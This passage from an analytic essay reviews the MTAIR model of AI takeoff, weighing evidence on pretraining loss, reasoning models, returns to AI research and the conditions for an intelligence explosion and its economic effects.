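Developers did find at least one important new method. They train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and "pretraining loss" (or "log-perplexity") measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Reinforcement learning then teaches it tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stage of training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but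 had capability scores of 127 and 149.

Progress across the industry sped up at around the same time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. This supports the commenter's point that an important insight could still be missing. However, a near-doubling of the rate of progress falls far short of the very large, sudden jump that the MTAIR team calls a discontinuity.

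Then pretraining sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

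Even an accurate loss curve measures intelligence only partly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not capture the kind of gain that separated o3 from GPT-4o. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a problem for the argument from the bitter lesson, because loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities arrive unexpectedly.

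### Did progress get easier, or did developers pay more for it?

Faster progress is evidence that improvements are easy only if each step took less effort. In discussing an earlier METR report, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) attributes part of the recent acceleration to extra research effort, including work done by AI, and the rest to progress becoming easier, as when reinforcement learning began to pay off. For a given acceleration, the less we attribute to extra effort, the more we must attribute to progress becoming easier.

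The sudden fall in pretraining loss looks more like the result of extra effort. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used its spare computing power. If so, the steep part of the curve comes largely from clearing a backlog, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone. gw doesn't insist that this is true, only that it is the default explanation others have to beat. That seems right, since it requires no change in how hard AI is to improve.

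The gains from reasoning look more like progress that became easier, though perhaps only once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could simply have come from adopting the same training method later, though many people attributed it to AI agents helping with research. If AI assistance had been a separate boost, we might expect the industry's leading edge to have sped up twice, to about four times its original pace, but it has not.

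Higher spending also accounted for part of the gain from reasoning. The length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year when *METR time horizons now 10x year* appeared, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can quickly multiply a small budget, but it can't keep doing so once that budget is most of its spending.

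The best evidence that improvement is getting easier would be a fall in the computing power needed for a given level of ability. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that requirement falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but changing some assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Researchers also had to work for these reductions, so a rapid fall doesn't show that each one took little effort.

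We also can't always separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger budgets. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A company would see most of the benefit only after paying for the larger run, but without the technique the same spending would have achieved much less. Davidson thinks this complication matters little given how AI companies probably measure their own progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

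## How does the model get from the analogies to takeoff speed and timelines?

Someone can be almost sure that hominin brains grew at an accelerating rate and still have little idea what that implies about AI. Rice and Martin therefore combine the analogies with a naive Bayes classifier, a rule that keeps the truth of each claim separate from its relevance. The rule is:

odds of "easy" after the evidence = odds before × ratio for claim 1 × ratio for claim 2 × …

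Each ratio is the probability of the claim if intelligence is easy to improve, divided by its probability if intelligence is hard to improve.

The post gives no numbers, so this example uses illustrative ones. It assumes that improvements are equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the neocortex has a 60% chance of being uniform if they are easy and a 40% chance if they are hard. If the neocortex is certainly uniform, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability of "easy" rises from 50% to 60%. If it certainly isn't, the probability falls to 40%. Someone who is 90% sure that it is uniform can take a weighted average of the two results: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, or 58%. This is one standard way to treat uncertain evidence, but the post doesn't specify which method it uses.

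Five certain claims, each with a ratio of 1.5, bring the probability of "easy" to 88%. Being only 90% sure of each claim lowers that to 83%, so doubts about the facts make little difference. Doubting their relevance has a larger effect, since ratios of 1.2 give only 71%. It is hard to see how anyone could tell whether 1.2 or 1.5 is the right ratio for a fact about the neocortex.

The classifier is "naive" because it treats the claims as independent once we know whether improvements are easy or hard. If the five claims all restate one fact, they should count once, and the answer is 60% instead of 88%. Several of the post's claims overlap. GPT-3's success is partly an instance of the bitter lesson, but the model counts them under different analogy areas. A small genome is a reason to expect the cortex to repeat one basic structure. The evolutionary record, the brain and the rise of science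 all concern the same species. Many of the claims also come from one side of one debate, and people who argue for a conclusion tend to collect facts that fit it.

Rice and Martin use the classifier for both questions about difficulty, so each claim needs a second ratio for whether difficulty grows exponentially beyond HLMI. Most of those ratios should be close to 1, because evolution and history contain no examples of minds well beyond the human level and so provide little evidence about how hard it is to improve one.

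### Is there a general ability to improve?

The general priors matter partly because they could rule out an intelligence explosion even if the analogies support one. Chollet starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems, and claims that intelligence exists only relative to particular problems. If the mind consists almost entirely of specialised parts, as the massive modularity hypothesis holds, there may also be no general ability for developers to increase.

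Yudkowsky replied in 2017 that the theorem averages over every possible world, including completely random ones, while the actual world has regularities that one way of learning can exploit in many fields. This seems right, since people have worked out quantum mechanics with brains that evolved for other purposes. But a method can be widely useful even if no single scale can rank every mind, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued against such linear models of intelligence in a 2026 paper.

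Recent mathematics is evidence against a ceiling at the level people had already reached. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checked every step, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, so the proof shows what a person and an AI can do together. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof, so this result does not address Garfinkel's worry about applied science.

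*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives more general reasons to doubt a nearby ceiling. (Daniel Eth also fitted MTAIR's parts together.) People were presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, which is no reason to think they are near the top. Human abilities vary widely, and people still gain from larger populations and more specialisation. Developers will also probably train the first AI able to automate AI research with far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, so there should be plenty of room to make training more efficient. The first two reasons are analogies with people, so they share the weaknesses of the post's analogies.

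### From four answers to a forecast

According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, AI software alone will produce an intelligence explosion if developers build HLMI and three conditions hold:

- improvements do not become exponentially harder beyond HLMI;
- there is no ceiling barely above the human level; and
- the intelligence already available limits progress more than outside processes do.

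HLMI could by definition do nearly all of the intellectual work of research, so it should speed up AI research along with everything else, unless AI research is a special case. Each of the three conditions rules out one way it could be a special case. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all three holding would be about 34%. They are probably not independent, since a person who agrees with Chollet will doubt at least two of them.

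There is also a hardware route, in which AI designs better chips, more copies of the AI run on them, and those copies design still better chips. No single AI has to become smarter. Martin and Eth acknowledge leaving out a third possibility, in which the loop can sustain itself only through software and hardware improvements together.

In the model, the chance of a discontinuity depends instead on how many breakthroughs HLMI requires. If improvements are difficult at HLMI, that number is probably large. Martin and Eth assume that the breakthroughs are of roughly equal size, so the last of four would be a much bigger step than the last of fifty. They count three major paradigms in AI so far (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps thirty smaller breakthroughs. "Few" remaining breakthroughs would mean at most two new paradigms and nine smaller ones, while a "huge number"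 would mean more than ten new paradigms and a hundred smaller breakthroughs.

"Few" breakthroughs can also mean none. In that case there is no last breakthrough to cause a jump, and HLMI requires only enough computing power. A jump then depends on whether a system with slightly too little computing power is almost as capable as HLMI. Martin and Eth give this a fixed probability for each type of HLMI and say this part of the model needs much more detail. Unused hardware isn't enough to cause a jump by itself, because developers might use it up gradually, but it can make a jump much larger.

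The last rule translates AI progress into economic growth. After an intelligence explosion, growth becomes roughly hyperbolic, so each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before. Without an explosion, the economy settles into exponential growth at a new rate. Martin and Eth base that rate on the speed-ups that came with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Those speed-ups alone suggest that the economy would double every few days or weeks. They then adjust the estimate, assuming faster growth when improvements are easy or the ceiling is distant.

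Their summary of four positions also covers whether HLMI would be distributed, meaning spread across many comparably powerful systems.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Takeoff speed | Hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way | Hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Economy doubles every few weeks or months | Economy doubles every few years, or more slowly |
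| HLMI is distributed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hanson and the sceptic differ only on speed, so in the model their disagreement has to come from the historical growth rates or the size of the adjustment. Lengthening the doubling time from two weeks to two years slows growth by a factor of about 50, and two past revolutions are too few to show whether that is reasonable. Martin and Eth also note that regulation, slow politics and sectors that resist automation could lengthen the doubling time or cause periods of stagnation, but they don't model any of these in detail.

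### What the module contributes to timelines

The analogies also affect the forecast of when HLMI will arrive. The MTAIR team considers several routes, including deep learning, artificial evolution and brain emulation, and takes the date of whichever succeeds first. It combines that date with estimates from the history of other technologies and from trends in automation, which depend little on the analogies.

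For deep learning, the team uses five "anchors" to estimate the computing power needed to train HLMI, four of them adapted from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. One anchor is the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another is the computation involved in evolving intelligent animals, which Cotra used roughly as an upper bound. If improvements look easy, the team puts more weight on the lower anchors, which makes the predicted arrival of HLMI earlier.

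Easy improvements also count against the hard paths hypothesis, the idea that environments rarely select for general intelligence in a straightforward way. If the hypothesis is false, suitable training data should be easier to find.

Some claims affect timelines without going through the classifier. Evidence that the brain has a simple design gives more weight to the anchor based on a human lifetime. The genome argument does the same for an anchor that sets the AI's number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in human DNA. Accepting the bitter lesson makes systems that mix learning with hand-written rules look less promising.

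This makes the probabilities hard to elicit. Easy improvements directly imply fewer remaining breakthroughs. They also imply an earlier HLMI and make the hard paths hypothesis less likely, and each of those implies fewer breakthroughs too. The calculation handles all three links correctly only if experts judge each one while holding the others fixed. An expert who gives an overall impression each time will count the same belief three times.

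### Is "exponentially harder" the right threshold?

Suppose that a system with intelligence *I* produces research in proportion to *I*^*a*, and that the difficulty of further progress grows as *I*^*b*. The rate of improvement is then:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*a* / *I*^*b* = *I*^(*a* − *b*)

Ord (2026) analyzes equations like this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If the exponent is 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, *I* goes to infinity at a definite date, which in practice means that growth becomes extremely fast until something outside the equation stops it. If it is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential.

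Now let *a* be 1.5 and *b* be 1. Difficulty only doubles when intelligence doubles, which is far from exponential growth, so the first of the three conditions holds. But the exponent is 0.5, so intelligence grows only with the square of time, and there is no explosion even if the other two conditions also hold. On this scale, the threshold includes cases that it should exclude.

If we count doublings of intelligence instead, the same difficulty grows exponentially, because each step multiplies it by 2^*b*. The threshold can then be too strict. Eth and Davidson define *r* as how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.4, each software doubling takes about 1.64 times as much effort as the last, and the MTAIR model would rule out an explosion because difficulty is growing exponentially. But if each software doubling also doubles the research that AIs can do,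 the next doubling takes 18% less time and progress keeps accelerating.

So the threshold means little until someone specifies the scale. Martin and Eth call intelligence an "inherently fuzzy concept" and suggest that a logarithmic scale might suit it better, but they don't apply this to the condition. A better question is whether difficulty grows faster than the research AIs can produce.

Ord adds a case that power laws like the one above leave out. If the rate of improvement is *I* × log *I*, growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote. Ord also argues that a vertical asymptote requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. An outside limit, such as every new system taking three months to train, would therefore prevent a vertical asymptote however large each improvement is, but growth could still be very rapid.

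### Intelligence and capability as one variable

Martin and Eth acknowledge that the model also simplifies by treating intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as a single variable. They give the example of a language model that goes from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on a test when it gets more computing power. Its error rate has fallen tenfold, perhaps exactly on trend. But if the smaller model could write news articles and little else, while the larger one can plan a year ahead and run a company, there is a discontinuity in usefulness that doesn't appear in the test scores.

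The forecasts are about usefulness, but most of the evidence about scaling is about test scores. The single variable also doesn't distinguish between a smarter AI and more copies of the same one, a distinction that has become central to later work.

### Measuring the returns directly

Researchers have since tried to use data to estimate what the classifier estimates from analogies. In Eth and Davidson's framework, an explosion requires *r* above 1. They cite an Epoch AI analysis that estimates *r* at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. After adding other kinds of software progress and then allowing for a fixed supply of computing power, Eth and Davidson guess that *r* is between about 0.5 and 2.

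Much depends on that allowance. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the input to AI research. They calculate that if AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips, the effective value of *r* falls to a third of its usual estimate, which puts all of their estimates below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that extra thinking can readily replace computing power in their baseline model, but hardly at all once they account for experiments near the scale of the largest systems.

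Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic about what extra thinking can achieve. An estimate from American manufacturing, if applied to AI research, would imply that even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. The note argues that this is implausibly low, because researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop them early. More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips. Still, it gives only a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. This is the MTAIR question about outside limits, but here the answer is a matter of degree, because a shortage of chips might stop an explosion at the start or only after software had improved enormously.

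These estimates mostly treat progress as growth in the number of AI researchers. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", because the AIs in such models need not become smarter. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably do little for the world.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the variable into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Capability has to grow because the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. As it grows, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, so efficiency has to grow too.

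Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion, which occurs in 49% of simulations. The true figure could well be lower, because the calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, the main objection in the other papers. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

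Precise figures can also rest on guesses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which is about another such forecast, complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses from five AI company employees. Even good measurements would describe returns at today's level of AI, while the MTAIR question is about returns beyond HLMI.

But researchers can improve these estimates by running experiments, which they can't do with the fossil record. Ho and Whitfill propose giving AI researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, although a test at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model.
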